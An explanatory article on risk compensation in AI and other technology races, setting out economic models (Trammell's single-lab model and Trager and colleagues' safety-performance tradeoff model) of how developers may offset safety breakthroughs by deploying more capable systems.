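# Risk compensation in technology races: when better safety technology fails to lower risk

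## What risk compensation means in a technology race

Risk compensation is taking more risk because an activity has become safer. For example, a driver whose car gets better brakes may drive faster and lose part of the protection the brakes offer. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea well known with a 1975 study of car safety, and economists also call it offsetting behaviour or the Peltzman effect. In a technology race, firms, laboratories or states compete to be first to build or deploy a powerful technology. Researchers have studied risk compensation in such races, mostly with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind and sometimes with nuclear or biological weapons, to work out whether better safety technology lowers the chance of disaster.

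Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive web app around a 2022 model of AI competition, introduces the problem with a thought experiment. Researchers discover how to make many AI systems act in line with human values, with fairly little loss of performance. They share the method with every relevant company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as they were before the discovery. Since every company has the method and the loss of performance is unlikely to have deterred them, one remaining possibility is that they used it and then deployed systems they would earlier have thought too dangerous.

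### What a developer chooses

Safety technology, written *S*, is the knowledge and tools that lower the chance of disaster at a given level of capability. A reliable test for hidden flaws in an AI system would raise *S*. Releasing a weaker system also lowers risk, but it would not raise *S* because the developer's knowledge and tools have not improved.

Capability, or performance, written *C*, is how powerful a system the developer makes or how widely the developer deploys it. An AI agent that can spend a company's money without approval has a higher *C* than the same agent with a manager approving each payment. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, interprets his version of this variable similarly, as what an AI system may do independently. For an atomic bomb, he interprets it as the bomb's yield.

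The survival probability, *P*, is the chance that no disaster occurs, and risk is one minus *P*. *P* decreases with *C* and increases with *S*. Polborn retells a case from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, said he would stop if the chance that the explosion would vaporise the earth exceeded roughly three in a million, which means he required a *P* of at least 0.999997. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had picked the right model of the explosion, and he suggests that a more realistic subjective estimate of the chance of disaster might have been 1 percent. The same problem applies to AI, since a developer acts on its own estimate of *P*, which may be some way from the true value.

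The available safety technology limits which combinations of safety and performance a developer can achieve. The safety-performance frontier is the curve showing the highest performance attainable at each level of safety. Suppose that with today's tools, two points on the frontier are a system of performance 50 with a survival probability of 0.99 and a system of performance 80 with a survival probability of 0.90. Modeling Cooperation compares choosing between them to investing in the stock market, where accepting a greater chance of loss brings a higher return if the loss does not occur.

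States also trade safety for performance, and they can do so without changing the technology itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes how President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could respond even if they lost contact with Washington. Eisenhower knew that this order also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

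A safety breakthrough pushes the frontier outward. In the example above, the developer might now reach performance 80 with a survival probability of 0.99. It can stay at 50 and keep the whole improvement as safety, or give up some of that safety for higher performance. But it may reach a performance boundary, a level beyond which going further is impossible or too costly, however safe the technology. A laboratory that already uses every chip it can buy, and would gain little from a larger system, is at or near such a boundary.

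### What a rival adds

With two or more developers, each one's best choice depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Two developers that each test their systems for three months before release are in equilibrium if neither would do better by switching to two months or four while the other stays at three. Both might still prefer that each tested for six. In *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of a race to build AI, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) suggest that developers could reach an equilibrium in practice by repeatedly trimming their precautions a little in response to each other, until none wants to trim further.

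To say what a competitor gains by trimming, a model needs a rule that connects performance with winning. Economists call it a contest success function. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, defines it as a function that gives each player's probability of winning from the efforts of all the players. In a technology race, performance takes the place of effort. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya review the usual candidates in *Contest Functions* (2012), and two of them matter most for races. For two competitors with performance *C*₁ and *C*₂, the chance that competitor 1 wins is

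ratio form: *C*₁ᵐ / (*C*₁ᵐ + *C*₂ᵐ)

logistic form: exp(*mC*₁) / (exp(*mC*₁) + exp(*mC*₂))

The ratio form depends on how many times better one competitor is than the other, while the logistic form depends on the size of the gap between them. A lead of 102 to 100 gives the same advantage as a lead of 12 to 10 in the logistic form, but a much smaller advantage in the ratio form. Polborn notes that the ratio form can also represent shares of a prize, so that a result of 0.7 means 70 percent of the market instead of a 70 percent chance of winning all of it.

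The exponent *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. In the ratio form, a leader ahead by 12 to 10 wins about 55 percent of the time with *m* = 1, about 71 percent with *m* = 5, and about 97 percent with *m* = 20. As *m* falls towards zero, the contest becomes a lottery. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search a wide space of ideas for one that works, because luck then matters a lot, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one.

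Winning matters more to some competitors than to others, partly because they differ in how much they mind a rival winning. Enmity, *e*, is how much a competitor loses when a rival wins safely, compared with winning itself. Armstrong and colleagues set the value of one's own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team that is sure to lose to a safe rival expects 1 − *e*, so it would accept any chance of disaster smaller than *e* if it could otherwise be certain of winning. With *e* = 0.3, it would accept a risk of up to 30 percent. Stafford and colleagues give the example that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to keep up with an American weapons programme, while Russia might.

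### Two effects of better safety technology

A breakthrough acts on the survival probability in two ways. There is a direct effect, the fall in risk that would follow if every developer kept deploying systems of the same capability. There is also a behavioural effect, the change in risk that comes from the capability developers choose once they have the better tools. For a single developer, the two add up as follows:

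d*P*/d*S* = ∂*P*/∂*S* + (∂*P*/∂*C*) × (d*C*/d*S*)

The left side is the total change in survival probability for a small improvement in safety technology, after the developer has adjusted. The term ∂*P*/∂*S* is the direct effect, which is positive because better tools make the same system less risky. The product that follows it is the behavioural effect. Its first factor, ∂*P*/∂*C*, is the change in survival probability for each extra unit of capability, and is negative. Its second factor, d*C*/d*S*, is the amount of capability the developer adds for each unit of safety technology. If this second factor is zero, as it is for a developer held at a performance boundary, the total change equals the direct effect. If it is positive, the developer is compensating, and the sign of the total depends on which effect is larger.

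As an invented example, suppose the risk, in percent, equals *C* divided by *S*. At first *S* is 1 and the developer chooses *C* = 20, so the risk is 20 percent. A breakthrough then doubles *S* to 2. If *C* stayed the same, the risk would drop to 10 percent, so the direct effect is a reduction of ten percentage points. The actual change in risk also depends on the developer's new choice of *C*.

| Response | New capability | New risk | Safety gain lost |
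|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 20 | 10% | None |
| Partial compensation | 30 | 15% | 5 of 10 points |
| Full compensation | 40 | 20% | 10 of 10 points |
| More than full compensation | 50 | 25% | 15 points, against a gain of 10 |

Under this formula, compensation is full exactly when capability grows in the same proportion as safety technology. Some writers use the term "risk homeostasis" only for this case, in which risk returns to its original level. The companies in Modeling Cooperation's thought experiment have compensated fully. In the last row of the table, the breakthrough has made disaster more likely.

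The derivative compares the situation before a safety improvement with the situation after developers have fully adjusted to it. Developers need time to build and deploy more capable systems, so at first the direct effect lowers risk and the behavioural effect offsets little of it. The derivative also measures the change in survival probability, which is not the same as welfare. A developer that compensates fully leaves the risk at 20 percent but gives its users a system twice as capable. Someone who values that capability enough could reasonably prefer the new situation, though many people would not if the disaster were the end of civilisation.

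### Moral hazard and crowding out

Writers often use "moral hazard" for any case in which protection leads to recklessness, but its usual economic meaning is narrower. A shipowner who insures a cargo may send it by a stormier route because the insurer will pay if the ship sinks. This is moral hazard, because the policy shifts the loss to the insurer without making the ship less likely to sink. Risk compensation occurs when an uninsured owner fits a stronger hull, which makes sinking less likely on every route, and picks the stormier route because the odds have improved. The owner still bears any loss. Stafford and colleagues make the same distinction, attributing risk compensation to a lower probability that a given action causes harm and moral hazard to shifting the harm to another party.

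*Green Moral Hazards* (Wagner and Zizzamia, 2021), a history of arguments against technological fixes for environmental problems, distinguishes moral hazard from risk compensation by who makes the decisions. In insurance, one party shields another from the consequences of its acts. With condoms, for example, the same person decides whether to use protection and how much risk to take, so Wagner and Zizzamia think "risk compensation" is the better term. They concede that public policy blurs the distinction, because a government that supplies or advertises a technical fix acts much like an insurer.

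AI developers are open to both risk compensation and moral hazard. If outside researchers publish a better safety method and a company responds with a more dangerous system, the company is compensating. If the company responds that way because a legislature has limited the damages it would owe after an accident, that is moral hazard. In either case, much of the harm from a disaster would fall on bystanders. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and it makes developers too willing to take risks both before and after a safety breakthrough. This willingness is moral hazard only when something shifts more of the harm away from the developer.

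Crowding out concerns the safety work itself. (Wagner and Zizzamia use the phrase more loosely, for any action that displaces another.) Suppose a company does ten units of safety work, and academics then contribute four units that the company would otherwise have had to do in part. If the company cuts its own effort to seven, the total rises from ten to eleven and not to fourteen. Outside work has replaced inside work, and the company may never have touched the capability of its system. Writing *s* for the outside work and *a* for the developer's own, so that *S* = *a* + *s*, gives an equation with room for both responses:

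d*P*/d*s* = (∂*P*/∂*S*) × (1 + d*a*/d*s*) + (∂*P*/∂*C*) × (d*C*/d*s*)

Crowding out means that the developer does less safety work of its own as *s* rises (d*a*/d*s* is negative), which reduces the amount of safety technology that reaches the system. Risk compensation means that the developer raises capability as *s* rises (d*C*/d*s* is positive). An observer who knows only that accidents have not become rarer cannot tell which of the two is responsible, and they call for different remedies. For example, a rule that sets a minimum level of safety effort limits how far the developer can cut its own safety work, but does not stop it from raising capability.

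### Why competition might strengthen the effect

Risk compensation can occur without a race, as it can among drivers and cyclists. Modeling Cooperation notes that a developer without competitors could also compensate to a worrying degree, but there are reasons to suspect that competition makes the problem worse.

Extra capability is worth more to a developer in a race. Besides the value of the better system itself, which a developer alone in its field would also gain, it brings a better chance of winning. The size of that gain depends on decisiveness. In the ratio form, when two competitors are level, a 1 percent improvement in performance adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of winning if *m* = 1, and about five points if *m* = 20. Better safety technology lowers the danger that comes with each such improvement, and where improvements are worth a lot, developers could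 be quick to respond by improving performance further.

Developers also have little incentive to show restraint. In Polborn's account, restraint lowers the probability of a catastrophe for all the players, but only the careful player becomes less likely to win as a result. Modeling Cooperation adds the absence of regulation to the conditions that make emerging technologies prone to risk compensation, since nothing then stops a developer from using a safety gain to increase performance.

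Rivals also react to one another. With two developers, the equation for d*P*/d*S* needs a behavioural term for each, and the two terms are linked. If one company deploys a more capable system after a breakthrough, the other's chance of winning falls, and it may raise its own capability in response. It may even move first, because it knows its rival has the same new tools. Hoy and Polborn, in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, treat offsetting behaviour as a game of this kind, in which each player's payoff depends on its own action and the others' average action.

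A dangerous race does not necessarily involve strong risk compensation. Competition may push capability up long before any safety breakthrough, and risk compensation depends on how much further capability rises afterwards. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) described how the AI company Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. This change loosened restraint under competitive pressure, but it would count as risk compensation only if it were a response to better safety technology.

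People in a race may also pay little attention to the level of risk. If they watch mainly whether they are ahead or behind, a safer technology gives them no new reason to speed up, and most of the direct effect could remain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies this question with human participants, varying the maximum private risk across three treatments to see whether they respond to the danger, their own taste for risk or their position in the race.

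## One developer with no rival

Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, studies a single AI lab that has no rivals and must decide how capable a system to deploy. Even this lab can respond to better safety technology by deploying a system so much more capable that a catastrophe becomes more likely.

### The lab's choice

In the model, people outside the lab first set the level of safety technology, *S*, and the lab then chooses capability, *C*. The lab does no safety work of its own, so outside work cannot crowd it out. The order matters because if the lab fixed its capability first and outsiders improved safety afterwards, the lab could not respond and the whole improvement would remain. Trammell suspects that people often picture the reverse order when they judge the value of safety work, and thinks reality involves some of both.

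Once deployed, the system either causes a catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the lab, and a safe system is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the technology relative to catastrophe. The lab's expected payoff is its survival probability times the value of a safe system:

expected payoff = exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

The survival probability, exp(−*C*/*S*), equals 1 when *C* is zero. Zero capability here means the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, rather than the absence of AI, so *k* already includes the benefits of harmless applications. One unit of capability is whatever increase adds one unit to the lab's payoff, so going from 1 to 3 need not take three times the computing power.

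Extra capability makes a safe system more valuable but makes survival less likely. To find the best balance, take the derivative of the payoff with respect to *C*:

exp(−*C*/*S*) × [1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*]

The exponential is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. The bracket is positive as long as *C* + *k* is below *S*, and negative once it is above. The payoff therefore peaks where the two are equal:

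*C* = *S* − *k*

If *S* is no larger than *k*, the lab chooses *C* = 0 and survival is certain. Otherwise, putting the lab's choice into the survival probability gives

*P* = exp(−(*S* − *k*)/*S*) = exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*))

The effect of better safety technology depends on the sign of *k*, as these examples show:

| Safety technology | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0 | *k* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* = 1 | *C* = 0, survival 1 | *C* = 1, survival 0.37 | *C* = 2, survival 0.14 |
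| *S* = 2 | *C* = 1, survival 0.61 | *C* = 2, survival 0.37 | *C* = 3, survival 0.22 |
| *S* = 4 | *C* = 3, survival 0.47 | *C* = 4, survival 0.37 | *C* = 5, survival 0.29 |

When *k* is zero, compensation is full and survival stays at 1/*e*, or about 0.37, however good the safety technology is. When *k* is positive, the lab overcompensates, so survival falls as *S* rises. Suppose *k* = 1 and *S* rises from 2 to 4. If the lab kept its capability at 1, survival would improve from 0.61 to 0.78, but it raises capability to 3 and survival falls to 0.47. When *k* is negative, compensation is partial, so survival improves.

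The lab adds capability until the proportional gain in the value of a safe system, 1/(*C* + *k*), equals the proportional loss in survival, 1/*S*. Doubling *S* halves the loss, so the lab continues until *C* + *k* has doubled. With *k* = 0, *C* doubles too, which leaves *C*/*S* and the risk unchanged. With *k* = 1, raising *C* + 1 from 2 to 4 triples *C*, from 1 to 3. With *k* = −1, raising *C* − 1 from 2 to 4 increases *C* only from 3 to 5.

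The value of *k* is usually positive, since most people think life without a new technology is better than a catastrophe. Zero and negative values are easier to imagine in medicine. For a patient choosing the dose of a dangerous drug, *k* is close to zero if they will die without treatment, and negative if their untreated life would be worse than death.

The lab itself gains from the improvement even when the chance of survival falls. With *k* = 1, its expected payoff rises from 1 at *S* = 1 to 1.21 at *S* = 2 and 1.89 at *S* = 4. Hoy and Polborn prove more generally that if people's choices do not affect one another, a free improvement in safety technology always leaves them better off. In one of their examples, better treatment reduces the harm from a disease from 10 to 9. People take less care, and their chance of catching it rises from 20 to 30 percent. The expected harm rises by 0.7,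 but they save 0.95 on precautions, so they are better off overall. Bystanders, however, bear some of the extra risk without sharing the savings.

### When capability reaches a limit

So far, the lab could always gain by making its systems more capable and deploying them more widely, if safety allowed. Trammell considers this unrealistic because doing so also costs more.

Suppose there is a performance boundary at *C* = 3, with *k* = 1. The lab behaves as before until *S* reaches 4, when its preferred capability, *S* − 1, reaches the boundary. Capability then stays at 3, so the survival probability is exp(−3/*S*), which rises with every further improvement in safety.

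| Safety technology | Capability, no limit | Survival, no limit | Capability, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S* = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *S* = 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| *S* = 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| *S* = 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| *S* = 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

With the limit, the survival probability falls from 1 to 0.47 as safety technology improves, then recovers slowly. Safety technology must reach about 58 before the probability is back to 0.95.

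In this model, the U is deeper for technologies that could add more value. If the boundary *C̄* is the highest capability worth having, survival is lowest when *S* = *C̄* + *k*, where it equals exp(−*C̄*/(*C̄* + *k*)). With *k* = 1, this minimum is 0.72 for a technology that could add at most half as much value as life already has (*C̄* = 0.5), and 0.40 for one that could add ten times as much as life already has (*C̄* = 10).

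Trammell doubts that compensation stops so abruptly at the boundary. He expects a 1 percent improvement in plane safety to increase carelessness or miles flown at least a little. If benefits level off gradually, gaining the last bit of value requires a very large increase in capability, as engineers ordinarily measure it, which adds a lot of danger. The lab would then stop slightly short of the boundary, and a safety improvement would still move it a little closer.

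Aeroplanes illustrate both sides of the U. Trammell argues that if they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early commercial uses were dangerous enough to keep flying rare. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 32 of the roughly 230 men who flew mail for the US Post Office between 1918 and 1927 died in crashes. As planes became safe enough for ordinary passengers, many more people were exposed to the danger. SlashGear's *Why 1972 Was The Worst Year In Aviation Safety* gives 2,389 deaths in airliner accidents that year, compared with 244 in 2024, when there were far more flights.

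Airline safety improvements could not keep causing more deaths, because reckless flying has few benefits. Trammell suggests that passengers would get a slightly cheaper ticket and skip a few minutes of safety video. Riskier flying therefore did not offset most of the later safety gains. MIT News reports that the risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

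The rise and fall is in total deaths, which depend on both how many people fly and how dangerous each flight is. Cheaper tickets and faster planes also attracted passengers, so the figures are consistent with the model, but we can't tell from them how much of the growth in flying came from better safety. For AI, the total is still the relevant measure, because *C* includes how widely a developer deploys a system. If a company halves the chance of disaster per copy of its system but runs four times as many copies, a disaster becomes more likely.

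Heroin is Trammell's example of an activity far from its boundary. It causes fewer deaths than alcohol, largely because its danger keeps most people away. He thinks that if it became as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does. He gives a similar explanation for the apparently strong compensation in motor racing, where a little extra speed can be worth a great deal.

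*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a related "dangerous valley". A developer will not deploy a very unsafe system, because a disaster would harm it too, and a very safe system is good for everyone. In between, a system can be safe enough for the developer to profit from deploying it but too dangerous for society to want it deployed. Safety work does harm if it brings a system into this range but no further.

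Their valley is a range in which deployment makes society worse off, and survival need not be lowest there. In Trammell's model, suppose *k* = 1 for everyone, but bystanders gain only half a unit from each unit of capability. Their payoff without deployment is 1. At *S* = 2 the lab chooses *C* = 1, and bystanders' expected payoff is 0.61 × 1.5, or about 0.91, so deployment makes them worse off. At *S* = 4 survival is lower, but their expected payoff is 0.47 × 2.5, or about 1.18. They lose from deployment only between *S* = 1 and about *S* = 2.8. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing and other rules that bring the risk a developer accepts closer to what society would accept.

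A ceiling on benefits also matters over longer periods. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a planner for a civilisation whose technology keeps advancing. Each advance raises the yearly chance of catastrophe unless the planner gives up some consumption to reduce it. At first the planner gives up nothing and the danger grows. As people become richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and the future is worth more, so the planner eventually gives up enough to bring the danger down. The 2025 version of the paper keeps this effect of wealth.

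In the 2024 version, civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of consumption levels off quickly enough to have a ceiling. In one illustrative simulation with such a ceiling, the probability of survival from the present onward is about 65 percent. The planner holds back because it has less to gain from taking risks, whereas Trammell's lab at its boundary has nothing to gain from going further. The civilisation model also does not isolate the effect of a safety breakthrough, so it is better evidence that a ceiling matters than evidence for any particular amount of risk compensation.

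### Cheaper capability and cheaper survival

Trammell explains the lab's behaviour with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes, and finds that carrots have become cheaper. If the two vegetables are much the same to her, she switches to carrots and buys fewer potatoes. If she wants a certain ratio of the two in her stew, she spends part of her savings on more potatoes. Economists call a case in between Cobb-Douglas preferences, where she values a basket at the number of carrots times the number of potatoes. She then buys more carrots and as many potatoes as before.

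For the lab, capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes. When *k* = 0, the lab's payoff is *P* × *C*, the Cobb-Douglas case. If safety technology reduces the survival lost for each unit of capability, the lab chooses more capability and the same survival. When *k* is positive, the payoff is *PC* + *kP*, so survival has some value even without capability. This makes the two better substitutes, and the lab responds to the same technology by giving up some survival for more capability. A government that wants more capability should therefore fund this kind of safety technology.

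Safety work acts exactly like a lower price of capability if it lets the lab multiply its capability by the same number, whatever capability it starts from, without changing its survival probability. In symbols, when safety technology goes from *S* to *S′*, there must be a number *m*, depending only on *S* and *S′*, such that

*P*(*C*, *S*) = *P*(*m* × *C*, *S′*) for every *C*

The function exp(−*C*/*S*) passes this test with *m* = *S′*/*S*. If safety technology doubles, the lab can double its capability at the same risk.

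To check that the result does not depend on the exponential, Trammell tries a second survival function, 1 − *C*²/*S*, set to zero when *C* exceeds √*S*. With this function, the first small increases in capability add almost no risk. It also passes, with *m* = √(*S′*/*S*), so quadrupling *S* allows twice the capability at the same risk. With *k* = 0 the lab chooses *C* = √(*S*/3), and survival is 2/3 whatever *S* is. With *k* = 1 survival falls from 0.89 at *S* = 1 to 0.80 at *S* = 5 and 0.75 at *S* = 16. The direction is the same as before, but the risk is much lower, so the first function's 0.37 is not a forecast.

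Trammell says his results also hold for a third function, *S*/(*C* + *S*), but this needs a qualification. The function passes the test, again with *m* = *S′*/*S*. However, the lab's payoff is *S*(*C* + *k*)/(*C* + *S*), which keeps rising with *C* whenever *S* is greater than *k*, so without a performance boundary the lab would never stop adding capability. With *k* = 1 and a boundary at 3, the lab jumps from *C* = 0 to *C* = 3 as soon as *S* passes 1. Survival drops from 1 to 0.25, then rises to 0.57 at *S* = 4. The test therefore identifies safety work that allows more capability at the same risk, but the size of the lab's response also depends on the shape of the survival function and on the boundary.

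Other safety methods can raise the probability of survival by the same proportion at every level of capability the lab might choose. This is like a fall in the price of potatoes, which lets the shopper have proportionally more potatoes with any given number of carrots. Each of the lab's options improves by the same factor, so the lab has no reason to change its choice. If a method helps proportionally more with less capable systems, the lab may even choose less capability than before.

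For example, suppose *k* = 1, *S* starts at 2, and the lab can deploy a system of capability 1 or 3. A narrow method makes only the weaker system safer, while a broad method doubles *S* and so makes both safer.

| Safety method | Capability 1: survival | Capability 1: lab's payoff | Capability 3: survival | Capability 3: lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
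| Narrow | 0.78 | 1.56 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Broad | 0.78 | 1.56 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

The lab starts with the weaker system. Both methods make that system equally safe, so an engineer who tested only that system could not tell them apart. The narrow method leaves the lab's choice unchanged and raises survival from 0.61 to 0.78. With the broad method, the lab chooses the stronger system instead, and survival falls to 0.47.

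Safety work cannot increase the survival benefit of reducing capability at every capability level. Survival is already certain at *C* = 0, so safety work cannot improve it there. For safety work to help at higher levels, the improvement must grow over some range as capability rises from zero, and over that range it encourages more capability. But close to the performance boundary, Trammell expects safety work to raise survival more at somewhat lower levels of capability than at the boundary itself.

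All else equal, he would therefore have safety researchers concentrate on the medium-capability systems that labs were going to deploy anyway, and be more careful about improving the safety of systems that labs are holding back out of fear. He also mentions combining safety work with a cap on capability. But labs already put a lot of effort into systems they are about to release, so outside work on those is more likely to crowd out their own, which is a reason to work on the most capable systems too.

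### When the lab misjudges the danger

The lab acts on its own estimate of the survival probability. In the model, a lab compensates even when its estimate is perfectly accurate, and a mistaken lab does not necessarily compensate more, so risk compensation does not require overconfidence.

Suppose the lab always thinks that safety technology is twice as good as it is. It then chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *k* = 0, its true survival probability is about 0.14, compared with 0.37 for a lab with accurate beliefs. This probability is the same at every level of *S*, so the lab still fully offsets any improvement in safety technology.

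The result changes if the lab misjudges how much an improvement helps. Suppose *k* is still zero and the lab treats the level of safety technology as *S*² instead of *S*. When *S* goes from 1 to 2, the lab thinks safety has improved fourfold and quadruples its capability. The actual probability of survival falls from 0.37 to 0.14. If the lab instead treats the level as the square root of *S*, it adds less capability than the improvement allows, and survival rises from 0.37 to about 0.49. In principle, the best safety improvements are therefore ones that labs underrate. But Trammell points out that a lab usually has to know about a method to use it, so there is little room to improve safety in secret.

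### How much compensation to expect

Trammell gives two conditions under which compensation should typically be more than full. Life without the technology must be better than the catastrophe, so that *k* is positive, and the developer's current benefit must be far below what it would be if safety were no concern. In the model with a boundary, these conditions hold while *S* is between *k* and *C̄* + *k*.

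Rational people can therefore give back all of a safety gain or more, although it is commonly believed that they give back only part. *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations* (Hause, 2006) also derives precise conditions under which offsetting behaviour outweighs a policy's direct effect. In its model of expected accident losses, the size of the offset depends on how quickly returns diminish, and it is relatively larger for people who are more averse to risk. Cautious people may have been holding back more to begin with, which leaves them more room to respond when the danger falls.

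Even so, Trammell expects compensation to be partial in most cases, and measured safety improvements usually seem to lower risk somewhat. One reason is that his conditions often fail, especially the second, because people already do many things almost as much as they would if those things were perfectly safe. People disagree about whether AI developers are holding back enough to meet that condition. In 2024 Trammell guessed that safety concerns were not yet limiting them much, but that this could change if systems came to offer enormous benefits along with large risks.

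The other reason is that developers take time to respond, so Trammell favours safety work in areas where labs would be slow to respond. This delay also makes compensation easy to miss. If a researcher publishes a safety method and sees no change in what labs deploy a month later, the labs may not have responded yet.

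## Companies racing after a safety breakthrough

Unlike Trammell's lab, the companies in Modeling Cooperation's thought experiment have competitors. The experiment comes from the safety-performance tradeoff model, which Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed to study how competing companies respond to a safety breakthrough.

The working paper on the model, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, does not appear to be publicly available, although Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a version from February 2021 and Modeling Cooperation cites one from August 2022. A public web app by Trager, Bova and colleagues, *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022), lets users explore risky AI competition by setting the parameters for two scenarios and comparing the results on graphs. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing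 the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the main results with words and pictures instead of equations. In a later funding appeal, *Modeling AI competition dynamics for better governance*, the group says it still maintains the app and that other researchers can access its code repositories.

### How the companies compete

Each company in the model chooses a point on the safety-performance frontier. Giving up safety improves its chance of beating its rivals and raises the benefit if no disaster occurs.

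A company can raise performance by investing more or by using its existing technology more boldly. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the example of a self-driving mode that a company could limit to highways or also allow on city streets, and refer readers to the Trager working paper for choices of this kind. A company could change such a setting quickly, so risk compensation might begin before the next generation of technology arrives.

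The app describes the frontier partly by its steepness, which is how much safety a company gives up for extra performance. A safety insight makes the frontier less steep, so a more capable system that used to add ten percentage points of risk might now add only five.

The announcement does not say which contest success function determines the winner. The example below therefore uses the ratio form with a decisiveness of 1, as Jensen and colleagues do in their own model, and should not be mistaken for the unpublished equations. Two identical companies choose performance *C*₁ and *C*₂. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and each unit of performance adds *t* to that risk, where *t* is the steepness. A company gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 otherwise, so enmity is at its maximum. The first company's expected payoff is its chance of winning times its chance of avoiding disaster:

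expected payoff = *C*₁/(*C*₁ + *C*₂) × (1 − *tC*₁)

It gains from more performance as long as *C*₂ − *tC*₁² − 2*tC*₁*C*₂ is positive. The companies are identical, so in equilibrium they choose the same performance, *C*. The expression then becomes *C*(1 − 3*tC*), which is zero when

*C* = 1/(3*t*)

The risk is *tC*, or one third, whatever the steepness.

### One breakthrough, step by step

Suppose each unit of performance initially adds about 3.3 percentage points to the risk. Both companies choose a performance of 10, so the risk is 33 percent.

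A breakthrough halves the steepness to one sixtieth. If both companies kept their performance at 10, the risk would fall to 17 percent. Modeling Cooperation draws this direct effect as an upward arrow from the old frontier to a safer point with the same performance on the new one.

But 10 is no longer the best choice. If the first company expects its rival to stay at 10, it does best by moving to about 16.5. It then wins 62 percent of the time instead of 50, and its own system carries a risk of 27 percent, still below the original 33. The rival's best reply to 16.5 is about 19.0, and the first company's best reply to that is about 19.7. The steps get smaller until both companies reach 20, where the risk is 33 percent again. A second arrow on Modeling Cooperation's graph shows this movement down along the new frontier, towards higher performance and lower safety.

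Much of the loss in this example comes from the companies' reactions to each other, and it also depends on there being a rival. Because the prize is fixed, a company alone in the contest would win with any performance above zero and would have no reason to take a noticeable risk. These companies take risks only to win, whereas Trammell's lab took risks because capability was valuable in itself.

The breakthrough also leaves each company's expected payoff unchanged at one half times two thirds, or 0.33. If both had stayed at 10, each would have expected 0.42. Both would therefore prefer an agreement to stay at 10, but each would have a reason to break it.

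Companies still offset the whole safety gain when there is less enmity between them. If a company values a rival's safe success at 0.5 instead of 0, the risk in the same example is 20 percent both before and after the breakthrough. The level of risk also depends on the shape of the frontier. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a finding by Trager's group that players choose more safety when the tradeoff is more concave, meaning that each further unit of performance requires giving up more safety than the one before. If risk in the example grew with the square of performance instead of in proportion to it, the companies would settle at a risk of 20 percent even with maximum enmity. A breakthrough that lowered the whole curve would again leave that risk unchanged.

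### The performance boundary

So far the companies could always respond by raising performance, but in the web app's model they may reach a performance boundary. Suppose the boundary in the example is 30.

| Risk added per unit of performance | Risk if both stayed at 10 | Performance chosen | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 points | 33% | 10 | 33% |
| 1.67 points | 17% | 20 | 33% |
| 1.11 points | 11% | 30 | 33% |
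| 0.67 points | 7% | 30 | 20% |
| 0.33 points | 3% | 30 | 10% |

The risk stays the same until the companies reach the boundary, then falls with every further improvement. Modeling Cooperation shows a similar pattern in the app, under the caption "Small safety insights have no effect". Total safety rises only once the cost of making systems safe has fallen far enough for companies to reach the boundary.

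Small insights can be useful because they add up. In the table, the first two improvements do not lower risk, but they bring the companies to the point where the next one does. Someone who judged each improvement by its effect on risk would call the first two failures and might stop funding the work just before it began to help.

Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because such companies would already be at the limit of how much risk they can take. If companies are somewhat careful and stay far below that limit, small improvements may encourage them to be more reckless, and only the largest improvements are guaranteed to make the outcome safer. In the two-state model by Stafford and colleagues, risk compensation likewise weakens or reverses safety gains when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

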